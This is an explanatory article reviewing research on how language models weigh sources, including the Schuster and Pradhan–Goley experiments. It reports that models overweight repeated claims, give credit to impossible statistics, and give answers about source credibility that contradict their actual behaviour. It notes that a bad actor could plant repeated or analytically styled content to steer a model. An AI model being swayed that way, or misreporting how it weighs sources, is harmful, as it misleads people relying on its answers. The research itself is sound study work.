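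A filter like this would remove most unreliable sources, but also many reliable ones. Suppose a search returns 80 pages from reliable sites and 20 from unreliable ones, and the model rejects 35% of the first group and 95% of the second. It keeps 52 reliable pages and one unreliable page, but 28 of the 47 pages it rejects are reliable. A reader who wants general background may not mind. When the answer depends on four good studies, though, losing one or two could reverse it, so the model should list the pages it rejects for a person to review.

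Most of the models' performance seems to have come from what they had learned about the outlets in training. Loru and colleagues repeated the test with only the web address of each outlet and scored the results with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high when a model finds most of the sites in a category and seldom puts other sites in it. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78, compared with 0.86 with the homepage, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.77, compared with 0.79.

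Loru and colleagues take this as a sign of epistemia, in which plausibility replaces verification. They argue that a model's rating can agree with an expert's even if the model didn't assess the source in anything like the way the expert did. NewsGuard's staff check whether a site corrects its errors and discloses its owners, while the models may have associated certain names and words with good or bad reputations.

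That is a fair description of the address-only result, but relying on reputation isn't obviously a fault. A librarian does the same when she names a trustworthy newspaper without opening today's edition. The models also did better than people in a smaller experiment. Loru and colleagues had 50 volunteers rate Italian news outlets, and compared the results for 27 of the outlets with those of agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents identified all the unreliable outlets, though they again struggled with the reliable ones. The non-expert volunteers classified unreliable outlets as reliable about as often as they did reliable ones.

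Reputation helps less when a site is unfamiliar to the model. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) gives four examples of Llama 3.3, another Meta model, rating unfamiliar sites. It agreed with the ratings service Media Bias/Fact Check on one. It marked the Witney Gazette down to medium credibility because the name suggested a small local news site. It gave a low rating to a think tank that the service rated highly, on the grounds that think tanks have an ideological slant. Four examples are too few to establish an error rate, but they show that the model can present a guess based on a name as a confident explanation.

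Even a perfect copy of NewsGuard's ratings would not reliably screen out bad studies. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* lists the nine criteria behind the ratings, which include correcting errors, labelling advertising and naming authors. A site that scores at least 60 out of 100 counts as reliable. A publisher can do all three of these things and still print a badly designed study. Cureus named its authors and eventually withdrew the faulty paper that presented bixonimania as real, but only after sixteen months.

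### Known names and repeated claims

A source's identity also affects the answer after the model has been given the source. Schuster and colleagues measured this in 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They wrote pairs of equally plausible statements about invented people, places and products, such as two different birth dates for the same person. Each model saw both statements and had to choose one. Because the subjects were invented, the model couldn't rely on prior knowledge of them.

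The researchers first recorded how likely the model was to choose version A when neither version had a source. Then they added an invented source to each and measured the change:

preference for A's source = P(A with sources named) − P(A with no sources named)

If a model chose A 50% of the time at first, and 60% of the time once A came from a government office and B from a social media user, its preference for the government office was 10 percentage points. The researchers showed every pair in both orders because models tend to favour the option in a certain position.

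The models ranked the sources similarly, with government offices first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to either kind of individual. All the models favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. They also favoured any named source over none, even though the names were made up.

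This ranking is a sensible default, and many people would choose a similar one. Schuster and colleagues do not recommend it for every case, because institutions can be wrong and individuals can be experts. They cite an early experiment in which Americans trusted the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more than the Soviet newspaper Pravda about atomic submarines. For the ophthalmologist, the ranking would place a health ministry's web page above a specialist's analysis even if the page were ten years old.

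Repetition alone reversed the ranking. The researchers paired one statement from a government office with a conflicting statement from social media, and presented the social media statement in three ways.

| How the social media version appeared | Average shift in preference | What the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate copies, from two different users | 34 points | The social media version |
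| Two separate copies, both from the same user | 30 points | The social media version |
| One copy, with two users named as its sources | 6 points | The government version |

One user saying the same thing twice had nearly as much effect as two users agreeing. When two users agreed but the text appeared only once, the models still favored the government source. The repeated text evidently influenced the models, while the number of people behind it hardly mattered. This is close to the worst pattern for the ophthalmologist, whose search returned an abstract and three reports of it.

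Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but in most cases it didn't fully restore the original ranking. Retraining a small model worked better. A user also can't find out how a model treats sources just by asking it. When Schuster and colleagues asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, in 38 of 195 comparisons the answers reversed the preference shown in the experiment.

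These results may not fully apply to the tools professionals use. The largest model tested was much smaller than today's leading commercial systems, and all 13 models had to pick an answer without reasoning first. A model that can reason at length may notice that two passages are the same, but copies on the web usually have different wording, which makes them harder to spot. The experiment used identical copies, so it didn't test how strongly a reworded press release would affect an answer.

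The last row of the table suggests an easy precaution. Before giving documents to a model, a user can merge the copies of a claim into one entry that lists everyone who repeated it. The entry still shows who agrees, but the claim appears only once. Schuster and colleagues warn that removing duplicates is harder with real documents than with their tables, and that it should take into account who the sources are. A news story reporting on an abstract may add an independent expert's criticism, which is worth keeping.

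Someone could also use repetition to mislead. A company or political campaign with a stake in the answer could do what the Gothenburg team did as a test, and it would not need access to the model. The best general defence is to trace each important claim to whoever first made it and ask what data they had. This avoids treating ten pages that lead back to one unsupported statement as ten pieces of evidence.

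### Open web, database or chosen documents

A user can let the model search the open web, restrict it to a curated database, or give it a fixed set of documents. A curated database, such as an index of medical journals or a collection of court decisions, contains only what its managers choose to include.

| | Open web | Curated database | Fixed document set |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it keeps out | Pages that rank low or that the tool blocks | Blogs, press releases and most news | Everything the user didn't choose |
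| What still gets through | Copies, content farms, planted pages, withdrawn preprints | Weak studies, retracted papers, fabricated references | The user's own bad choices, outdated copies, what the model learned in training |
| What to record | The request, model, date, searches and every page opened, with saved copies | The database, date, exact search terms, filters and number of results | Each document's title, identifier, version and download date, and how the user chose it |

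The open web has the widest coverage, and some of it is valuable. Regulators post safety warnings on their own sites. Trial registries list studies that never reached a journal, which gives the ophthalmologist some protection against publication bias. But she also gets everything that bixonimania's inventors relied on, and the ranking of results can change from week to week.

That makes an open search the hardest kind to record. A list of the links in the final report isn't enough, because the model may have opened other pages and rejected them, and those are part of the search too. Links also stop working. Someone who kept only the addresses of the two bixonimania preprints could no longer show a colleague what the papers had said. If the tool keeps a log of its searches, she should save the log rather than ask the model to list the searches afterwards, since the model may get the list wrong.

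A curated database would leave out the press release, the news story and the blog post, which are copies, but it wouldn't show her that the abstract and the two small clinic studies may be unsound. If the seven remaining sources are all taken at face value, with the same Bayes factors as before, the odds in favour of the two-year interval fall from about 77,000 to 1 to about 77 to 1. That is still a probability of nearly 99%, compared with the 32% she reached by appraising the sources.

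The database may also leave out sources she needs, such as a guideline published only on a professional society's website or a study too recent for the index. Its great advantage is that a colleague who uses the same terms, filters and cut-off date should get nearly the same list, and can then argue about what she excluded. If an agent writes its own search terms, the search is harder to repeat unless the agent reports them word for word.

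A professional who gives the model a fixed set of documents knows exactly what it was given. This approach suits questions where the relevant material is limited and someone has already appraised it, such as the contracts in a dispute or the trials in a published review. For an open question, the risk shifts to her choice of documents. If she uploads the papers she happens to have on her computer, the model's answer will neatly restate what she already believed.

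She can combine the three. She might search a medical database first, then search the open web for guidelines, registered trials and safety warnings that the database missed. She would check each source for retraction, merge duplicates, appraise what remains, and then give the documents to the model with her notes on their quality. This takes longer than typing a question into a search tool, mostly because of the appraisal. If she doesn't have time, a database search with a retraction check is a reasonable minimum, as long as she treats the result as a summary of unappraised sources.

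Her record should list each document she left out and why. A note such as "Duplicate of the conference abstract" takes a few seconds to write, and it lets the next reader see that the six favourable sources did not come from six separate studies.

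## Whether models notice impossible statistics

Even after checking for retractions and merging copies, the ophthalmologist could still be misled by a genuine, current study whose numbers can't be right. If one of the small clinic studies gave a margin of error far too narrow for its number of patients, she would have good reason to distrust it, and she could find the error with a calculator. Pradhan and Goley, who work at Amazon, tested whether language models give a source less weight when its statistics are impossible.

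### Four sources and one estimate

Each model read a conversation from a workplace messaging app and had to give a single number. In the venture capital version, an investment team wants to know what share of a technology company's customers stay with it. A senior partner offers a guess, a colleague passes on one figure from a bank and another from a customer, and an in-house analyst reports a result from a statistical model. The marketing version is about the return on an advertising campaign, where 4.2× means $4.20 of revenue for every dollar spent. In the public health version, a county's epidemiologists estimate how many residents have an infection, because officials may have to close schools.

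Each source could give a high or a low figure, so the number of other sources that agreed with the analyst varied, and sometimes none did. The researchers also wrote the analyst's message in six forms. The venture capital versions are below.

| Form | What the analyst adds to the figure of 75% |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | Only that it comes from a model of customer losses |
| Sound method, no statistics | 18 months of sales data, 2,400 accounts, a correction for comparing several customer groups |
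| Sound method, valid statistics | The same method, with a 95% confidence interval of 72–78% |
| Sound method, impossible statistics | The same method, with an interval of 74.97–75.03% and a tiny p-value |
| Misplaced jargon, no statistics | Technical terms that don't suit the task, and 2,400 accounts |
| Misplaced jargon, with statistics | The same terms, with a figure for how well the model fits |

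A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of many repeated studies. A narrow interval means the estimate is precise.

Pradhan and Goley ran the experiment on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two open-weight models, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think. They built 2,304 versions of the thread for each of the three settings and collected 20 answers to each version, changing the names every time, for a total of 138,240 answers per model.

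To measure how far the analyst pulled the answer, they used a Source Preference Index:

index = (model's estimate − consensus) ÷ (analyst's figure − consensus)

The consensus is the average of the other three sources. Say the partner gives 45%, the bank 48% and the customer 45%, for an average of 46%, while the analyst gives 75%. The score then runs from 0 for an answer of 46%, which gives the analyst's figure no weight, to 1 for an answer of 75%, which gives the other figures no weight. An answer of 65% scores 19/29, or 0.66. Averaging all four figures would give about 53%, which scores 0.25.

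### Are the numbers really impossible?

The venture capital flaw is easy to prove. For a proportion of 0.75 in a sample of 2,400, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 2,400), or about 0.0088. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, so it should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%, a width of about 3.5 percentage points. The planted interval is 0.06 points wide. The analyst would need around 8 million accounts for an interval that narrow, and correcting for comparisons among several groups would, if anything, widen the interval.

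The ophthalmologist can run the same check on any percentage that comes from a known number of independent cases. If 5% of 400 patients got worse, for example, the interval should be roughly 3% to 7%.

In marketing, the planted flaw is a p-value of 0.00003. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the campaign had no effect. The analyst describes an experiment in 14 regions, some of which didn't see the advertisements. Pradhan and Goley assume that each group had seven regions and that the analyst used a permutation test, which recalculates the result for every way of dividing the regions. There are 3,432 ways to choose seven regions out of 14. Even if the actual division gives the most extreme result, the p-value can't be below 1/3,432, or about 0.00029, which is roughly ten times the planted value.

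But the analyst mentions neither a seven-seven split nor a permutation test, and other tests have no such minimum p-value. The analyst also gives an interval of 3.1× to 5.3× for the return. With that interval, an ordinary t-test on 14 regions would give a p-value below 0.00001, which is even smaller than the "impossible" one. The supposedly valid p-value of 0.006 is harder to reconcile with the interval, so a competent reviewer might query the valid message and pass the "impossible" one.

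The public health flaw is a correlation of 0.97, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Noise in two measurements limits how closely they can track each other:

highest expected correlation = √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

Reliability here means the share of a measure's variation that is real rather than noise. If two measures each have a reliability of 0.75, the ceiling on their correlation is 0.75. Pradhan and Goley put the ceiling for wastewater and clinical data at 0.75 or lower, and the highest published correlation at about 0.87.

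At least two published correlations are higher than that. *Wastewater surveillance and an automated robot* reports 0.99 between coronavirus levels in a hospital's wastewater and its confirmed cases, using 10-day averages, and *Precision public health in schools enabled by wastewater surveillance* reports a best result of 0.925 at one school campus. Both sites are small, and averaging over several days removes noise, which makes a higher correlation possible. The figures for larger areas are lower. *Association between SARS-CoV-2 levels in urban wastewater and reported COVID-19 cases* found 0.79 and 0.77 in the city of Changsha, China. *When case reporting becomes untenable* compared wastewater from sewer lines in Fulton County, Georgia, with the county's daily cases and found rank correlations of 0.54 to 0.71 at all sites but one, which had 0.34. A county epidemiologist who saw 0.97 should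 ask how the analyst got it, but couldn't call it impossible.

So only the venture capital message contains a flaw that a reader can prove from the message alone.

### The same claim, alone and in company

Pradhan and Goley first showed each model the analyst's message by itself, told the model it was a statistical reviewer, and asked for any statistical issues. All six models criticised every message, including the valid ones, so objections alone did not distinguish flawed messages from valid ones. The researchers therefore counted only reviews that identified the planted flaw. A separate model classified the reviews, and it agreed with one researcher's independent classifications on 95 of 100.

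They then counted how often the models' reasoning questioned the impossible figure when the same message appeared in a thread. The count covers five models because OpenAI doesn't release GPT-5.4's reasoning.

| Model | Venture capital: alone / in thread | Marketing: alone / in thread | Public health: alone / in thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 100% / 15% | 15% / 1% | 96% / 2% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 100% / 29% | 7% / 2% | 97% / 2% |
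| Haiku 4.5 | 100% / 24% | 0% / 1% | 84% / 6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 95% / 16% | 1% / 5% | 93% / 4% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 97% / 12% | 0% / 1% | 75% / 1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% / unknown | 23% / unknown | 20% / unknown |

Some reviews were impressive. For example, Opus calculated what the venture capital interval should have been and concluded that the planted one was about 50 times too narrow.

Questioning the analyst's figure often had little effect on a model's answer. In one venture capital thread, the other three sources averaged about 82%, while the analyst claimed 49% with an interval 0.06 points wide. Sonnet described the interval as suspicious in its reasoning and wrote "Something seems off." It then gave the analysis significant weight and settled on 52 to 55%, an index of 0.82 to 0.91. When the three Claude models questioned the figure, they still endorsed the analyst in 48 to 77% of venture capital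 cases and 84 to 96% of cases in the other two settings.

The effect on the estimates was small too. When the analyst stood alone, the index averaged 0.56 across the six models with valid statistics and 0.51 with impossible ones. Much of that influence comes from the description of the method, which is the same in both messages. To isolate what the statistics add, Pradhan and Goley compared both with the version that has the method but no statistics:

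credit recovered = (index with impossible statistics − index with none) ÷ (index with valid statistics − index with none)

The answer was about 74%. They argue that it would be 0% for a rational reader, who would give impossible statistics no more credit than no statistics at all.

A precise number might pull a model's estimate toward it even if the model doesn't trust the source. To rule this out, the researchers asked each model which source it would rely on most, instead of asking for an estimate. The models chose a lone analyst 76 to 100% of the time when the analyst gave impossible statistics, compared with 7 to 36% when the analyst made a bare claim. They evidently regarded the analyst with statistics as the most credible source.

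### What the averages conceal

Pradhan and Goley can conclude that models fail to use an ability they have only if there are cases where a model can find a real flaw but ignores it. The marketing results don't include such cases. The best model identified the flaw in 23% of reviews and two models never did, so the models' acceptance of the figure shows a lack of knowledge, if it is an error at all.

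Every model could find the flaw in venture capital, but the results there differ sharply between models. The paper's appendix gives the analyst's share of influence, calculated from how much the estimate changes when each source switches between its high and low figures. A share of 25% means the model treats the four sources equally.

| Model | No statistics | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics | Credit recovered |
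|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% | 0% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 35% | 65% | 51% | 53% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% | 62% |
| Qwen3 32B | 33% | 44% | 40% | 64% |

Opus and Sonnet gave the impossible interval no credit, as the researchers' standard requires. Haiku and the two open-weight models gave it more than half the credit they gave a valid one.

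These shares average over every thread in which the senior colleague gave a figure, including those where all four sources agreed, while the 74% figure covers only threads where no other source agreed with the analyst. But the experiment on choosing a source also used analysts no other source agreed with, and it supports the same reading. In venture capital, Opus picked the analyst as most credible 94% of the time when there were no statistics, 98% with valid ones and only 52% with impossible ones. It picked the analyst as least trustworthy 31% of the time with the impossible interval and never with the valid one. Sonnet also picked the analyst as most credible less often, falling from 81% with no statistics to 72% with impossible ones. Haiku's share rose from 51% to 76% when it should have fallen.

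The pooled results hide this because the other two settings show the opposite pattern. In marketing, Opus gave the analyst an 80% share with the "impossible" p-value and 77% with the valid one. Averaging the three settings can therefore show almost no difference between valid and impossible statistics, even though Opus clearly responded to the one indisputable flaw.

The public health results may be better evidence that models fail to use an ability they have, but they aren't conclusive. Five of the six models usually identified the correlation of 0.97 as too high when they reviewed the message alone. In the thread, however, the same correlation raised the share of Haiku's answers favoring the analyst from 51% to 68%, compared with 62% for valid statistics. A model that is told to look for problems and finds some in every message will probably object to a very high correlation whether or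 not it is wrong. Given the published figures, giving weight to 0.97 also isn't clearly a mistake.

The two tasks are also hard to compare because the researchers changed both the number of sources and the instructions. They asked the model to find statistical issues in the lone claim, but asked it for an estimate from the thread, where its stated role was to help a team "aggregate" estimates. A model might overlook the flaw in the thread because three other sources distract it or because nobody asked for a review. Asking for an estimate from the lone claim, or for a review of the whole thread, would help to separate these explanations. The researchers also tried adding instructions to check the statistics in the thread, but where these lowered trust in impossible figures, they lowered trust in valid ones as well.

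It can also be rational to endorse a source after spotting a flaw in it. The venture capital analyst has 18 months of data on 2,400 accounts, while the partner has a hunch. If the analyst only mistyped the interval, 75% could still be the best figure in the thread. But an impossible interval means that someone made a mistake or invented a number, and either makes the rest of the work less likely to be sound. A careful reader would trust this analyst less than one who gave no interval. By that stricter test, Opus and Sonnet still give the analyst too large an influence share, and only their choices of the most credible source reflect the lower trust.

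The written reasoning doesn't fully show whether a model noticed an impossible statistic. Opus questioned the venture capital interval in 15% of its reasoning, but the rate at which it picked the analyst as most credible fell by almost half. Either the interval affected some answers without Opus questioning it in writing, or the model that classified the reasoning missed some doubts. A researcher who checked 100 of those classifications disagreed with the model in 19 cases about whether the text questioned the source.

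### Precision, jargon and agreement

Pradhan and Goley designed the six messages around research on how people judge credibility. They cite an experiment by Eriksson (2012) in which a meaningless equation made non-experts rate research more highly, and one by Weisberg and colleagues (2008) in which irrelevant neuroscience terms made bad explanations more convincing. Jerez-Fernández and colleagues (2014) studied precise numbers, which people take as a sign that the speaker is confident. These surface cues may work because they are often right. For example, someone who gives a figure to one decimal place has usually measured something.

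Misplaced jargon swayed most of the models less than it swayed the people in those experiments. When the models made estimates, a message full of technical terms from the wrong field influenced them little more than a bare claim did. For example, the venture capital analyst's mention of a "heteroskedasticity adjustment", a technique for handling uneven variation in data, added almost no influence. OLMo was the exception when the researchers asked which source was most credible. It chose a lone analyst 9% of the time when the analyst made a bare claim and 78% of the time when the analyst used jargon and statistics.

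Pradhan and Goley add that people stop trusting precision once it is recognisably impossible, while models don't. Their experiment had no human participants, so the comparison relies on other researchers' studies, which used different tasks. It also relies on the average across models, which doesn't describe what Opus and Sonnet did in venture capital.

Two cues had almost no effect on the index. Giving the authority figure a senior role left it unchanged on average, which is arguably sensible, since the partner gave no evidence. Mentioning a conflict of interest moved it by only 0.018, compared with 0.445 for replacing a bare claim with a sound method and valid statistics. The weak response to conflicts of interest is more worrying in principle, but many of the disclosures were indirect. For the bank, the added line was "Same analyst who priced their B round", so the model had to infer that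 the bank had a stake in an earlier valuation. Other lines barely described a conflict, such as a remark that an advertising platform had recently changed how it counted sales. A plain statement that the analyst would earn a bonus from the deal might have had more effect.

The way the analyst presented the figure had a large effect when nobody else supported it and almost none when most of the others did. Pradhan and Goley consider this a security risk, because someone who wants to mislead a model only has to write in a credible analytical style on a question where there is no consensus against them.

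Part of the pattern is arithmetic, though. When the analyst gives 75% and the others average 46%, the gap is 29 points, so trusting the analyst more can move the estimate a long way. If the partner and the bank also give high figures, 85% and 82%, the average of the other three rises to about 71% and the gap shrinks to about four points. Trusting the analyst more can then hardly change the estimate. The researchers recognise this and make their main comparisons between threads with the same amount of agreement.

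Agreement among sources is also weak evidence that the analyst's numbers are sound. The ophthalmologist's six favourable sources agree, but three of them only repeat the abstract. If one of the small clinic studies had an impossible interval, the thread experiments suggest that the style of its statistics would matter little among so many agreeing sources, but its agreement would still push the answer toward a longer time between examinations.

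### Inside two open-weight models

Pradhan and Goley looked for a cause in the internal calculations of the two open-weight models, Qwen and OLMo. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each of these two models has 64. At each layer, the model represents every word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers.

They first used probes, simple classifiers that test whether those numbers contain a particular piece of information. To build a probe, they averaged the numbers at the end of the prompt over threads with a sound method, did the same for threads with misplaced jargon, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction along which they could score new threads. To check that a probe hadn't just learned the vocabulary of one setting, they tested it on another. For example, they tested a probe built on venture capital threads on public health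 threads.

Each probe's score is how often it ranked a random thread of one type above a random thread of the other type, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. The method probe scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. A probe for valid versus impossible statistics scored only 0.52 in Qwen and 0.56 in OLMo.

The method result held up when the researchers removed the effect of message length in OLMo, and when they removed the effect of technical-term density in both models. They accept that the probe may detect whether a method suits the task rather than whether it is valid. That would still be useful for a model to represent, and it fits the finding that misplaced jargon had little influence on the estimates.

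The result for statistics is harder to interpret. When the models were given one claim at a time, the probes separated valid from impossible statistics with average scores of 0.87 and 0.88, and the paper describes the drop in threads as suppression. But those averages count a probe as successful even if it gets every case backwards. A probe built on public health claims separated the venture capital claims perfectly but labelled the valid ones impossible, which would be odd if the models had a general sense of whether statistics are valid. The venture capital and marketing probes agreed with each other, but the impossible messages in both settings contain p-values with long strings of zeros, so the probes may have been detecting the zeros.

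Within venture capital, a probe on OLMo scored 0.995 at separating valid from impossible statistics, so the model did represent the distinction, at least as a difference in the digits. The researchers found no version of this distinction that carried over between settings, in any layer or with a more flexible probe.

A probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. Causal tracing tests for use. The researchers added random noise to the model's representation of the words the analyst used to present the figure, which changed the estimate. They then restored the original numbers at one layer and one part of the text at a time, and measured how far the estimate went back:

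recovery = (restored estimate − noisy estimate) ÷ (original estimate − noisy estimate)

In Qwen, restoring the analyst's words had a strong effect in the lower layers, which faded higher up. Restoring the position just before the model's answer mattered most in the upper layers. This suggests information about the presentation passes from the analyst's words to the answer somewhere between layers 46 and 55. The curves for valid and impossible statistics were almost identical.

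To make the method work, the researchers forced the models to begin their answers immediately, without reasoning first, and measured only the expected first digit. This measure is crude because the first digit can fall when the percentage rises. In the public health setting, a rise from 2.8% to 10.5% lowers it from 2 to 1.

Their last method, direct logit attribution, splits the score that a model gives each possible next word into the amounts added by each component of the model. The researchers used it to calculate how much each component favoured the analyst's figure over the consensus. In Qwen, the components together favoured a lone analyst's figure when the analyst had a sound method, and the consensus when the analyst used misplaced jargon. Their combined contribution barely changed when impossible statistics replaced valid ones. The method counts only what each component adds directly,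 so it could miss a correction that works through several components in turn.

The three methods agree, but their coverage is limited. The probes cover Qwen and OLMo, the tracing covers Qwen in all three settings but OLMo only in venture capital, and the attribution covers only Qwen. Qwen and OLMo both gave the impossible venture capital interval more than half the credit they gave a valid one. Opus and Sonnet gave it none, but nobody outside Anthropic can run these tests on them. The internal results may well explain why Qwen failed, but they can't show that the same mechanism operates in models that behaved differently.

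### How far the results carry over

The ophthalmologist's task is very different from a fixed thread of four short messages. Her sources run to many pages and contain hundreds of numbers, along with tables that a model could check against each other. A model therefore has more chances to find an error, but also more material in which to overlook it. She also wants a reasoned answer rather than one number. An advantage of the artificial thread is that the researchers changed only a few characters between some versions, so they can attribute a difference in the answers to the statistics, which is rarely possible with real papers.

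Some details in the paper are inconsistent. The sample threads in its appendix are labelled as ones where the analyst stands alone, but in each one the senior colleague sides with the analyst. One quoted passage of marketing reasoning refers to an interval of 3.797 to 3.803%, which appears in none of the marketing messages. The paper also states that Sonnet's index differed by no more than 0.03 between valid and impossible statistics, but its baseline figures are 0.72 and 0.64, a difference of 0.08. These inconsistencies don't overturn the main results, but they make an independent replication more valuable.

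Extra reasoning didn't remove the problem in the four models where the researchers could switch it on and off. Further training helped only slightly when they tested OLMo at four stages. From the first stage to the last, the gap in the index between valid and impossible statistics grew from 0.02 to 0.06, while the gap between a sound method and misplaced jargon grew from 0.44 to 0.61. Pradhan and Goley suggest that models have little opportunity to learn from their training text that published statistics can be inconsistent, because they nearly always are consistent.

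In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) varied how informative and reliable the evidence was and measured language models' confidence. Confidence rose as it should when the evidence was true, but didn't consistently follow the rules of probability with other kinds of evidence. This agrees with the general complaint that models don't adjust properly for the quality of evidence, though the models tested are now old.

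*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) tested newer models on a much more clearly defined problem. Each model was told the mix of coloured chips in two or more urns, saw one chip, received a report about another, and gave the probability that a particular urn was in use. In nine of ten configurations, the models combined the evidence correctly to within rounding. So newer models can do the arithmetic when they are given the contents of the urns. In the ophthalmologist's case, the model must first estimate how likely a clinic study is to be sound, because no one provides that probability.

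A repeat of the thread experiment on current models would be more informative if it used only flaws that a reader can prove from the message, as in the venture capital setting, and reported each setting separately. It should also include a version in which the analyst gives no interval. Without that version, the results couldn't show whether a model ignores an impossible interval or rewards it.

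## How models weigh real studies of uneven quality

Readers of real studies often have to judge how much a weakness in the method, such as patients dropping out, should count against the result, because flaws as clear as an impossible interval are rare. Researchers have asked models to make such judgements about single studies, to draw one conclusion from several studies, and to revise a probability as results arrive.

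### Appraising one study at a time

Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials is a standard form. The original version, RoB 1, has seven headings, and reviewers mark each one as low, high or unclear risk. The 2019 revision, RoB 2, has five headings and an overall verdict of low risk, some concerns or high risk. Published reviews contain many completed forms, so researchers can have a model fill in the form for the same trials and compare its answers with the reviewers'.

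Two raters will sometimes agree by luck, especially if most trials get the same verdict. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, gave ChatGPT-4o the methods sections of 75 trials. Its overall risk-of-bias rating matched the Cochrane reviewers' on 50.7% of them. Chance would have produced 37.1% agreement, so kappa was about 0.22, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Of the 53 trials that the reviewers rated high risk, ChatGPT rated 12 low risk. It may have missed some problems because it saw only the methods sections, while the reviewers could also read the results, where papers usually describe patients who dropped out.

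Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, used full papers and registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. They tested spring 2025 versions of OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek V3, Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and xAI's Grok 3. Kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.39 on 100 trials that Cochrane reviewers had rated with RoB 1, and from 0.06 to 0.13 on 100 trials rated with RoB 2 in meta-analyses from leading medical journals.

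Human experts don't agree much either. Nyrhi and colleagues put the usual kappa between trained reviewers using RoB 2 at 0.15 to 0.20, and Rose and colleagues cite studies in which people agreed with each other on 16 to 81% of ratings. For all four models, the confidence interval for RoB 2 includes both zero and the human level. Even a model that appraised every trial perfectly would often disagree with ratings this inconsistent. The RoB 1 result is easier to interpret because the best model fell short of the agreement trained reviewers typically reach.

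The errors also differed between models. When using RoB 2, o3, DeepSeek V3 and Grok 3 flagged at least 94% of the trials that reviewers had some concern about, but they also flagged most of the others. Reviewers agreed with only 38% of o3's high-risk ratings. Gemini identified only 5% of the high-risk trials. If the ophthalmologist used these ratings to decide how much each study should count, she would discount nearly every study with any of the first three models, and with Gemini she would give too much weight to almost all the high-risk trials. She might also get a different rating if she asked again. When the researchers repeated the RoB 2 assessments, each model's agreement with its own earlier ratings had a kappa of only 0.34 to 0.52.

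More detailed instructions may help, though the evidence is thin. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, Lai, Lin and Liu (2026) rewrote RoB 2's decision trees as explicit rules and had OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a model from early 2025, rate 29 trials twice. When "some concerns" and "high risk" are counted as one category, the model's ratings matched the Cochrane reviewers' on 73% of headings the first time and 76% the second.

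Those figures are less impressive given that the reviewers rated 79% of the headings low risk. Someone who wrote "low" every time without opening a paper would have matched the reviewers more often than the model did, but would have found no problems. On its first attempt, the model found 19 of the 31 problems that the reviewers had identified, and flagged 27 headings that they considered low risk.

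Lai and colleagues also looked at why the model and the reviewers disagreed. In 55 of 74 cases, the model had picked out the same facts from the paper but drawn a different conclusion. This fits the earlier finding that models are much better at extracting facts than at appraising them. But the reviewers' ratings weren't flawless. One set contained a typing error, and one of the 29 trials was later retracted.

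The reasons models give for their ratings reveal some specific mistakes. Leucuța, Urda-Cîmpean and colleagues (2025), in *Risk of Bias Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using QUADAS 2*, tested four models on ten studies that each compared a medical test with a more trustworthy one, called the reference standard. The models answered 11 questions about each study from QUADAS-2, a checklist for this kind of research. Two human experts agreed on the correct answers, and a model got credit only if its reasoning was also right. The average score was 73%.

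Some models got blinding backwards. They read that the person performing the reference test didn't know the new test's result, and concluded that the person performing the new test didn't know the reference result. Others relied on superficial cues. One accepted a reference standard partly because the paper described a "standardized clinical history", and some treated a test's wide use as evidence of its accuracy. Models also missed that excluding patients with poor-quality images makes a test look better than it is. This matters to the ophthalmologist because a screening clinic can't exclude patients whose photographs are blurred.

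### Drawing one conclusion from several studies

A model could appraise each study badly and still reach the right conclusion, for instance if the good and bad studies happened to agree. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) tested models' conclusions directly. To build their test, MedEvidence, they turned each of 284 conclusions from 100 Cochrane reviews into a question, such as whether deaths were higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. Each model received the studies that the reviewers had used, but not the review, and had to choose from "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data".

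DeepSeek V3 did best of the 24 models, with 62% of its answers correct, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 60%. There were 53 questions that all 24 got wrong. Models trained to reason at length didn't consistently do better, and extra training on medical text generally made models worse. The models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower", and worst when it was "uncertain effect", which they seldom chose.

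One question that every model got wrong shows how this happens. During the coronavirus pandemic, a trial compared ten days of isolation with continued attendance and daily testing for pupils and staff who had been in contact with an infected person at school. The models had the trial's full text and were asked whether the rate of any infection confirmed by a PCR laboratory test differed between the two policies.

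DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference" and cited a ratio of 0.96 between the infection rates under daily testing and isolation, with a confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.22. But that ratio covers only symptomatic infections, and the question was about all confirmed infections. Even for symptomatic infections, the interval runs from a rate 25% lower with daily testing to one 22% higher, which is too wide to show that the policies are equivalent.

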